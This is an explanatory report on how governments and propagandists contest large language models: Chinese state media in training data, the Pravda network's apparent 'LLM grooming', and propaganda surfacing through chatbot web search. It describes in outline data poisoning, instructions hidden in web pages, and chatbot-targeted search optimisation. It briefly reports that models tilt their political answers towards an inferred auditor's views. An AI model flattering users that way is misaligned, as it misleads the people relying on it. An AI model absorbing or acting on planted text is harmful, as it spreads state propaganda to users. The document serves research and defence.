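# Language models as contested resources in geopolitical competition

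## What is contested in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can answer questions, translate letters, summarise documents and write software. Companies build products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on these models. People now ask them things they used to look up in a search engine or a newspaper, and armies, firms and hackers use them for work, so governments have begun to care who controls them. China's cabinet, the State Council, called AI "a new focus of international competition" in a 2017 plan. The plan ranked a stronger international position first among the opportunities AI offered China, ahead of national security and economic development, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues. Sweden's Psychological Defence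 Agency funded the report.

A model becomes a contested resource when rival parties want something from it that they cannot all have, or that one wants to deny another. They want to influence its answers, use its abilities, or reproduce those abilities in a model of their own. How much a party can get depends on which stages of the model's life cycle it can access.

### From web text to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages, beginning with collecting text. Developers gather an enormous amount, mostly from the web, then remove duplicates and unwanted material. Anyone who publishes on the open web, whether a newspaper, a hobbyist or a ministry, can contribute without asking permission or knowing it, and attackers can put up pages for that purpose. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues,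 2026) points out that producers of high-quality text are making it harder to collect while governments give theirs away. This shifts the mix of available text towards government material before developers make any choices. Censors shift it further by removing text that would otherwise have been available.

In pretraining, a language model predicts how billions or trillions of passages continue. After wrong predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can intervene directly. States can influence pretraining by controlling its supplies, as the United States does by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.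 Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that, once a model is trained, developers cannot easily remove the effect of a particular source without damaging the model.

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer gives it sample answers to imitate, then rewards the replies that human raters prefer and penalises the others. This teaches the model what to refuse, how to handle a disputed border, and how warm or guarded to sound. The developer chooses these behaviours, and a government with power over the developer can demand that the model give particular answers or avoid particular topics.

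The model then goes into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Such products usually also include standing instructions, a text that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally never see. Changing these instructions requires no training. Small changes around a model can have visible political effects. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok steered it towards one political topic. A business that builds on somebody else's model writes its own standing instructions.

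Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and the pages they find are added to the text that the model continues. This gives publishers another, much faster way to influence answers, since a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. Whoever ranks the search results also influences the answers, and people can try to do the same by hiding instructions for the model in a page.

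Finally, the user's language and wording affect the answer, and the user may be an attacker looking for a phrasing that gets past the safeguards. A filter may still block the reply before it reaches the screen. A researcher who tests the bare model through a programming interface bypasses the public app's standing instructions and web search, and so may collect answers that no ordinary user would see.

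### Closed and open-weight models

Outsiders' access to a model depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access, so it can change the model's standing instructions, monitor for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

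The model appeals to ministries and armies because they can run it on their own servers, where no foreign company can read their questions or cut off the service. But the model still reflects its developer's training. In a qualitative study of models from ten companies, Colville and colleagues found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing those models had learned. The licences do not require these developers to disclose whose model they built on.

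### Chance in the answers

What a model computes at each step is a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from the list, adds it to the text and starts over. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the usual formula for the probability of a token *v*:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}/\tau}}$$

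Here $z_v$ is the score the model assigns to the token, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Low temperatures favour the top-scoring token. If the only candidates are two words with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 97 per cent of the time at temperature 0.3. Even at 0.3, an answer with twenty such choices has only about an even chance of using the favoured word in all of them, and each departure changes the text on which all the later words depend. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it.

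Commercial services return different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. At that setting the software always picks the top-scoring token, so the answer should not change. Żatuchin attributes the variation to rounding in the arithmetic, the way providers batch requests, and the hardware. Providers can also change the systems behind a service without changing the model's version number, so the same questions may get different answers in March and in May.

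A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, even in the same language. If an investigator asks it about Taiwan once in English and once in Chinese and gets two different answers, the language may not be the reason. The investigator has to ask the question many times in each language and check whether the answers differ more between the languages than within each one.

How many times is a harder matter. Żatuchin works on the brands that chatbots recommend, and is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. In his simulations, a test with five runs detects even a large difference only 15 to 19 per cent of the time; detecting it four times in five takes 15 to 25 runs. The necessary number also depends on how far apart the things under comparison really are. If $\sigma_q^2$ is the true variation between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ the variation between repeated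 answers to one question, the average of *n* runs has a reliability of

$$G=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_r^2/n}$$

and reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes $n = 4\sigma_r^2/\sigma_q^2$ runs. Across 250 distinct questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question, reliability after five runs was only 0.27, with an uncertainty interval that reached down to zero. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after the author withdrew earlier ones that rested on synthetic data, and they concern brands, so political answers may behave differently. The reasoning carries over even if the numbers do not: small contrasts between near-identical questions need far more repetition than large ones.

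In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), several models answered multiple-choice survey questions four times each at temperature 1, and most repeats gave the same answer. When the prompt suggested that the asker was partisan, the answers shifted by about five times the spread between identical runs. Rewording a question or changing its format can also move a model's measured political position, according to studies reviewed in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026). Testing a single rewording therefore provides about as little evidence as asking a question once.

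### Influence, use and possession

Influence over a model's answers is open to the most people, since anybody with a website has some. It is also strictly a contest, because an answer closer to one government's account is usually further from its rival's. For example, Colville and colleagues found traces of the Chinese Communist Party's policy of "guiding" public opinion in the models of all ten companies they tested.

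Using a language model requires only an account or a download. One government's use does not prevent another's, so the dispute is over who gets access and on what terms. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) lists both a US Army experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 models for battle planning in a military video game and the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky's use of language models to write phishing messages.

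Possession means having the abilities in a model one controls, where the original developer cannot filter answers or close accounts. A developer can gain them cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *2028* (2026), an essay arguing for tighter US controls, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for this purpose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with those laboratories. Several of the leading ones reject the charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

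### Who holds what in late 2026

The strongest public models are American and closed, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at the start of December 2026. According to an index by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

Among open-weight models, however, China leads the United States. *The ATOM Report* (2026) dates the change to December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model overtook the best American open model on Arena, a public ranking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between an open-weight model and the closed frontier as the time since a closed public model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro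 and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. By this measure, anyone with enough hardware can now download and run a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic's customers were using at the start of September.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April a US government testing centre put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. In late November Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap for Chinese models might grow to nine months because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. These estimates cover different models and tests. They also compare only released models, and a laboratory may have reached a given score in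 private well before release.

Many researchers use open-weight models despite a few months' lag. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of 2026 research papers that relied on a single family of language models used an open-weight one, and that Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of that open-weight use. The general public mostly uses American chatbots, on a scale that explains governments' interest. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Bloomberg report.

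### Planned and unplanned influence

Some of the influence on these systems is deliberate and some is unplanned. Waight and colleagues, who traced news scripted by the Chinese state into training data, believe that its effect on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Officials wrote the articles for newspaper readers, other websites copied them, and the programs that collect web text for training picked up the copies. The result resembles data poisoning, the deliberate planting of text to change a model's behaviour, except that nobody intended it.

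A government might publish text in bulk so that programs gathering training data will collect it, a practice called LLM grooming. Or it might order the developers under its authority to make their models give certain answers. Developers also cause effects they did not want. Google, for example, suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures.

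An audit, which scores a model's answers to fixed questions, cannot show whether a flattering answer about a president stems from an influence campaign, a legal order or a national press that prints little but praise. To show intent, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a directive, a contract, a law that binds the developer, or a network of websites with hardly any human readers.

The remedy depends on whether the skew is deliberate. Governments can expose or sanction a campaign, but if the skew arises because independent newspapers put up paywalls while official sites stay free, there is nobody to sanction, and the developer's choice of training text has to change. Waight and colleagues worry that an unintended skew could become deliberate. A state that learns its domestic press has been influencing foreign chatbots may continue on purpose, with articles that look the same as before.

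## State media in training data

Government text has an advantage on the open web because it is free, while newspapers that depend on subscribers use paywalls. Some of them, such as the *New York Times*, are also suing AI companies for using their work without payment. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets can afford to stay free because they have avoided the financial losses that severely weakened newspapers in democracies.

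Language models are also more likely to memorise sentences that appear many times in their training data, and dozens of newspapers may print a government script word for word on the same day. Other websites then copy all or part of it. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in fixed wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and little used outside the country, because the model then has little else to learn from. They tested this idea in six studies, five of them on China.

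### Official wording in a Chinese training set

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the text used to train language models. By February 2024 it held more than 250 billion pages, collected over 17 years. Researchers clean the pages and publish them as training sets, such as CulturaX, which contains 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose exactly what they train on, but anyone can search CulturaX.

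In their first study, Waight and colleagues compared the dataset's nearly 190 million Chinese documents with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, regardless of which outlet publishes it. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that team members had linked to central government scripts in earlier research. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

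To find copies, the researchers split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many sequences they shared. They treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles with 300 distinct sequences each would reach that score if they shared about 60. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

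Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The paper also reports that the matches outnumber Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to one. That ratio compares official wording found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. In the paper's fairer comparison, which counts Wikipedia's wording wherever it appears, the state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common.

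Only 12.2 per cent of the matches were on a known Chinese government or news site, compared with 7.6 per cent of all the Chinese documents. A developer who blocked all of these sites would still collect most of the matched pages. The ten sites with the most matches include those of the Xinhua news agency and the central government, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Few of the matched pages were complete reprints, and most shared only some passages with the official article. So the 3.1 million figure mainly measures how far official wording has spread through the Chinese web.

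### Passages that models can recite

Waight and colleagues had no access to commercial training data, so they looked for traces of it in the models' output. Models can reproduce a small part of the text they trained on, and a model that correctly completes an obscure passage was probably trained on it.

The researchers used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and the 1,000 that best distinguished the other text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at temperature 0, and compared the continuation with the real one. They counted it as a match if fewer than four characters in ten would need changing. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, at least as many as they completed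 of the phrases typical of other text.

Those rates do not measure how much state media the companies used, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often. The rates could also have arisen because official phrases were easier to guess. The researchers tested this by counting how many ways each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million web documents. Forty-four per cent of the ordinary phrases had only one continuation, and many of these were disclaimers and copyright notices, which websites repeat exactly. Only 6 per cent of the official phrases had a single continuation, so they were harder to guess.

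Official phrases appear on so many websites that a model could have learned them without seeing a state newspaper. To test whether the models had trained on whole articles, the team took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The five models produced 50 near copies in about 32,000 attempts, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Opus all completed a 2015 report on a Chinese interest-rate cut, including the new rates of 5.1 and 2.25 per cent. The number of near copies is small, but the passages were chosen at random, and the test was only meant to show that some such articles were in the training data.

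### Extra training on scripted news

None of this shows that the text changes the opinions a model expresses. The cleanest test would be to train a large commercial model with and without state media, but that would cost far too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so nearly everything it learned about Chinese politics in Chinese would come from the experiment.

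The researchers made three versions of Llama 2 with extra pretraining. The first trained on scripted news, and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third trained on a random sample of Chinese web text, excluding anything resembling state-coordinated media. Each version then received the same short post-training in English so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, the new version's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

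After only 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The versions trained on unscripted news and ordinary web text also became more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the web-text version answered yes, the unscripted-news version answered no and described a hybrid system, and the scripted-news version called China a democracy. Not every answer fits this order, as the web-text version also answered that local elections in China are fair and that the country has a multi-party system.

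The comparison between the versions matters more than the 80 per cent figure. Training on any Chinese text moved the model somewhat towards Beijing's positions, so some of the effect comes simply from training on Chinese. Scripted news moved it further than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and the researchers can attribute that difference to the articles.

The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. A model trained on mainland newspapers may therefore also give Taiwanese readers different answers, even though Taiwan's own press is free.

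The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The team trained Llama 2 on the scripted news last, without mixing in other text, and late examples tend to change a model more than early ones. The effect shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial developers post-train in many languages, so some of the slant may not remain in their products. However, repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the same overall result.

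### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues preregistered this prediction and tested it on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked about leaders, institutions and the political system in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing the original language of either answer.

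Over 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time. If the language made no difference, the figure should be near 50 per cent, and the gap of 25.3 points has to be compared with what luck could produce. There were about 630 individual judgements, but they are not independent, since all nine people read the same two answers and a lopsided pair would sway them all. It is safer to count each question once, like a single toss of a coin. The standard error, the typical distance between the average and 50 per cent through luck alone, is then about 6 points, and the gap is

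$$\frac{0.753-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/70}}\approx\frac{0.253}{0.060}\approx 4.2$$

standard errors. In 70 tosses of a fair coin, 53 or more heads come up about once in 100,000 tries.

That calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the questions resemble each other. All 70 come from 18 templates, such as "Is LEADER a dictator?", filled in with different names. If each template counted as only one toss, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The correct figure lies somewhere between the two calculations. On 191 questions about other countries, the raters chose the Chinese version 52.8 per cent of the time, less than one standard error from an even split.

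The 75.3 per cent figure measures only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The study then used language models as judges so that it could cover more models, on 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 72.6 and 84.0 per cent. Larger models memorise more of their training text, which would explain the pattern, though the study did not test this. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Because the judges came from the same companies as the models they judged, the researchers checked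 their verdicts against human ones. Correcting for the judges' errors barely changed the results.

Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations by people who shared their transcripts in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

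The researchers estimated that only 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. They read 98 of these conversations. In 46, users asked ChatGPT to write something, and in 29 they asked it a question. Much of the writing was for school essays and work tasks. A slant in the model could therefore reach people who never used a chatbot, through an essay or report that someone else handed in.

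### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's press would dominate the text in that language. They asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their politicians, in both the national language and English. They measured press freedom using the annual index from Reporters Without Borders, a campaigning organisation for journalists.

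The models more often gave a kinder answer about a country in its national language than in English when the country's press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, Claude's answers were about equally favorable in both languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The pattern held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English, with one exception (Claude 3 Sonnet against Chinese), and with other measures of media freedom. It largely disappeared for questions about the United States and China, which suggests that it comes from how text in each language describes that language's own country. If some languages just produced more polite answers, answers about the United States would have been more favorable too.

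Only ten of the 37 countries fall in the two least free categories, and they differ from Norway in many ways besides press freedom. Most are poorer, and several have languages with little text online. People there may also write about their government differently for reasons unrelated to censorship. A correlation across 37 countries cannot separate these influences.

### Cause and correlation

The Llama experiment is the only study in which researchers changed what a model learned and observed the result. It shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the Chinese government. The searches of CulturaX show that such text was available, and the memorisation tests show that commercial models have seen at least some of it. The bilingual audits are also experiments, in which researchers asked the same question in different languages. They show that language changes the answer,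 but not why.

State media in the training data is one possible reason that models are more favorable to China when they answer in Chinese than in English. Chinese text with no link to the state might also be friendlier to China than English text, as results from the Llama version trained on ordinary web pages suggest. Post-training could also be the cause, if developers put more work into English answers than Chinese ones. Models might even be adjusting to their audience. Earlier audits found that answers shift when a prompt hints at the asker's politics, and a question in Chinese is a clue to who is likely asking.

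Waight and colleagues concede that each of their findings has other possible explanations, some more benign, and that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They argue that state control of the media fits all six results best. Their conclusion is reasonable, mainly because the rival explanations cover fewer of the findings. Friendlier Chinese text does not explain why scripted news had more effect than other state-controlled news, and adjustment to the audience does not explain why models reproduce text from party newspapers. But the studies do not measure how much of the 75.3 per cent is due to state media. Only a developer could do that, by training the same model with and without the official text.

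The commercial models in the paper are also old, but Messing (2026), a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on current ones. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be, with a correlation of -0.89 across 38 countries. Every current model tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In a comparison of nine models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, and some of its English answers repeated slogans from state media.

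The newer models also memorised far more of the test phrases. Messing had expected this of larger models, and the newer models complete more ordinary web phrases too, so the increase does not show that the share of state media in their training data has grown. Waight and colleagues disclose that Messing took a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper, and that he holds financial interests in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The original audits mostly covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

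A developer could eliminate the language gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it. The state media text would still be in the training data, but outside researchers would lose their best way of detecting its influence.

In a smaller test on vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way governments do, most clearly where a language is spoken mainly in one country. In this case the influence is useful, because a parent who asks in the national language may get the national schedule.

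### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Nobody seems to have planned for Chinese newspaper scripts to end up in American chatbots, but investigators believe that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes partly for AI systems to read. In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of how much of the network's material Common Crawl has archived.

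Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still a very small share, since Common Crawl adds about 2 billion pages in each monthly release, and 40,000 would be one page in 50,000 of a single release. By comparison, official Chinese wording appears in about one in 60 of CulturaX's Chinese documents. DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda pages to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and more so in languages with less text. That could happen on a topic that hardly anyone else covers. The lab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, though those documents trained it to react to a trigger, not to express different opinions.

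The lab could not test whether any model has learned from the Pravda pages. The test required a large base model, meaning one without post-training, and the lab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The evidence therefore shows only that the pages are in the archive.

In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama the article's opening, the model continued it almost word for word. This shows that the article was in Meta's training data, but not that Llama would repeat the story as fact to someone who asked about laboratories in Ukraine, since a model can recite a text and still answer according to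 the many others that contradict it.

Two other operations left little trace. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in Common Crawl by the end of 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. The sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, send the browser an almost empty page with a JavaScript program that fetches the article. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so none of the archived Glassbridge pages that DFRLab spot-checked contained an article.

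Common Crawl could capture some press releases on the same Glassbridge sites because they did not depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced one almost word for word. In it, China's state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War during a 2023 American summit on democracy. The release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned it from there.

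The Pravda sites are easy for software to read. A website can publish a file, robots.txt, that specifies which pages web crawlers may collect. The file can also link to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. The Pravda sites provide both, so a crawler can work through the list. A crude site that allows crawling leaves thousands of pages in a web archive, while a modern newspaper that loads its articles with JavaScript, requires a login and blocks crawlers may leave none.

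### What developers let in

Meta removes duplicates from the pages it collects, filters them and scores their quality before training, so a page in Common Crawl may not be used to train a model. DFRLab draws the same conclusion from the Doppelgänger result. However, a model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was missing from its training data, because models memorise only a small portion of that data. The RT article had been archived 17 times, and the lab thinks this repetition is why Llama could reproduce it. Llama could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages that appeared once each and be unable to reproduce any of them.

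The lab is most concerned about small developers and those who release open-weight models, because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously. It recommends auditing the archives and removing harmful material before training, since an operator can block a website from a chatbot's search results at any time but can't remove a text from a trained model.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian language technology company Tilde and trained partly on CulturaX. Tilde first excluded websites on lists of banned propaganda outlets, including those that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, but still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. This is to be expected given the Chinese findings, in which nearly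 nine in ten matches came from outside the known official sites.

The developers also filtered the Russian documents by subject. A statistical program sorted them into 200 groups based on which words tend to occur together, and the developers deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Russian still had 77.5 billion tokens in the training data, more than any other language except English, German, French and Polish.

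Sorting by subject ignores what a document argues. A Kremlin column about Ukraine and an exiled Russian journalist's report on the same events use many of the same words, so they would tend to land in the same group. Deleting that group would therefore remove the worst Russian writing on these subjects along with much of the best, including memoirs, historical research and the work of the Kremlin's own critics. When asked in Russian about the Second World War, the model has to rely mostly on what it learned in other languages. It may also have a data void in Russian, which propaganda could fill if someone connects the model to a search engine. The developers have also made a political choice of their own about what the model may learn from Russian speakers' text, although they stated it openly and gave their reasons.

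Developers could use a narrower filter that searches for official wording, as Waight and colleagues did, and removes only documents that contain a lot of it. They would need a collection of scripted articles for every government that concerns them, and the filter would also delete articles that quote an official speech at length to criticise it. Tilde's subject filter covers only Russian, so an English article from the Pravda network would get past it unless the site was already on a list of banned outlets.

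## Propaganda that reaches chatbots through web search

Even if a developer filters its training data as strictly as Tilde did, its chatbot may still quote Kremlin propaganda that it finds when searching the web. Much of the public alarm about Russia and chatbots concerns this problem. Researchers disagree about how often it happens and whether anyone is deliberately causing it.

### From question to citation

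The model first turns the user's question into one or more search queries, which usually keep the question's distinctive words. If someone asks about a small Ukrainian village that only Russian sites mention, the search engine looks for pages that name the village and returns only Russian sites.

The search engine ranks pages from an index it has already built. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study of chatbot citations by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's, while OpenAI has used both Bing and Google and now discloses less. A planted page has to get into one of these indexes and then rank near the top. Website owners have long used search engine optimisation for this, and Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that now sell a version aimed at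 chatbots. Links from trusted sites can also make a page look more authoritative. Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, reports that Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, found someone systematically editing Wikipedia articles to add links to pro-Kremlin sites. Wikipedia was the source that chatbots cited most often in FDD's study.

Software then opens some of the results and copies passages into the text that the model continues. Propagandists benefit at this step when other publishers block AI systems. FDD cites a study by a public relations firm, BuzzStream, in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages for answers. Miller's team at the British think tank Demos found that 98 per cent of the pages of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under Western sanctions, set no limit on how much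 text AI crawlers could take.

When the model writes its answer, it can adopt a page's claim, attribute it to the page, dispute it or leave it out. The chatbot then usually lists some of the pages it found as sources. A planted page can therefore be listed as a source for an answer that contradicts it, or influence an answer without being listed.

### The Pravda network

Viginum exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. It counted 193 sites and traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The more common name, Pravda network, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. "Pravda" is Russian for truth. The older site Pravda.ru has a different owner and is not part of the network.

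By early 2025 the network was publishing in dozens of languages for readers in 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a proprietary catalogue of false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The sites copy or translate nearly all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, and its sample left out some of the most active sites.

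Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German public broadcaster NDR analysed the German edition and found more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 730 a day. In June 2026 the site published only about 100 a day. NDR also found that 80 per cent of the sources were Telegram channels. Some belonged to Russian state media, and others had names such as "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy".

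Very few people read the network's websites. NewsGuard cites web traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English sites and 1,006 for another, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The main reason to think the sites are meant for machines is that few people read them. The American Sunlight Project also found the pages so awkward for human visitors that it concluded their purpose was probably to get text onto the web, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". DFRLab found the sites unusually easy for crawlers to read and thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. NewsGuard cites John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and who told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

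This case is circumstantial. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but he does not run TigerWeb. A contractor with cheap software and a client impressed by volume could also explain why there are so many articles and so few readers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

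### Grooming or data voids

The two best-known attempts to measure the network's effect gave very different results. In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. One prompt asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one came from a pretend propagandist who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their 450 answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no clear answer in the rest. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten gave reasons, although he had not banned it.

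NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western chatbots. On this view, chatbots repeat the claims because the network has put so many copies of them online.

Alyukov and colleagues suggested a less dramatic explanation, that chatbots cite such sites when they hit a data void (a topic on which reliable sources are scarce) and have to use whatever the search returns. Centrum.cz reports that when a journalist from the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, a pro-Russian figure in Estonia, faced a treason charge, the answers repeatedly cited the Russian state agency TASS. This may be an example of a data void, since few outlets outside Estonia have much reason to cover the case.

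If flooding the web works, the network should turn up in answers to many kinds of question, whereas if data voids are responsible, it should turn up mainly where better pages are missing. On 22 April 2025 the team put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through their ordinary web pages, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each city. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

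| | NewsGuard, early 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different questions | 45, about 15 claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
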